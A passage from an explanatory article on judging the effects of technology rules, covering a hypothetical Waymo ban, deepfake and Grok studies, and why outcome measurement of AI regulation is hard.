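Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. At Waymo's rate, there would be about 0.7. For every million miles that people drove themselves because of the ban, we would expect about 3.3 extra injury crashes. The ban would still reduce injuries if it prevented more than that, for example by keeping a car from driving into a road crew.

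The 82% is an average, so it isn't enough to judge whether the ban was right. A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver in ordinary traffic and still be worse at recognising a closed road. The number of extra crashes also depends on what passengers do instead. Somebody who takes a slower Waymo ride through the city loses time but little safety, while somebody who drives home on the freeway may lose both time and safety.

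The ban's effect also depends on how long it lasts. If it makes Waymo repair the fault within weeks, the ban will do little harm and later passengers will be safer. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Regulators could consider a narrower rule, such as keeping the cars away from freeways with construction work. That would preserve more of the benefit, provided Waymo could give its cars reliable information about where the work was.

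### Why so few studies measure outcomes

Only the Italian and deepfake studies estimate what would have happened without a rule, but they don't measure the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The Italian studies measure effects on programming instead of privacy, and the deepfake study counts posts without measuring how many people appeared in them or how much distress they suffered. The Grok figures measure something closer to the harm but have no comparison group.

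Many of the rules are too new to have measurable effects. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, and its ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that December. Researchers can count published documents immediately, but the rules' effects on people's lives may take years to appear.

The worst harms are also rare, so even a very good law can look useless for a long time. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of going ten years without a disaster rises only from 82% to 90%, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the law worked.

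Comparison groups are hard to find because companies often sell the same model everywhere. If a European rule leads a developer to change its model worldwide, Americans get the change too, so comparing Europeans with Americans would show no effect even if the rule had helped everyone. Governments also tend to react to the same scandal at the same time, as they did with Grok.

Companies also hold much of the data. Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because they were public, but they can't count what people make in a private app. Many victims never learn that a fake image of them exists. Regulators can demand internal records, but they often keep what they learn confidential while a case is open.

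Governments could make their rules easier to evaluate by collecting data before a rule takes effect and by introducing it earlier in some places or industries than in others. Researchers already have a first measurement for the EU's ban on undressing tools, because Shultz and colleagues published their search for deepfakes of European politicians about two months before the ban began. Repeating the search in a year would show whether fewer politicians appear on the sites it covered, and adding politicians from countries without a ban would help show whether the law caused any drop.
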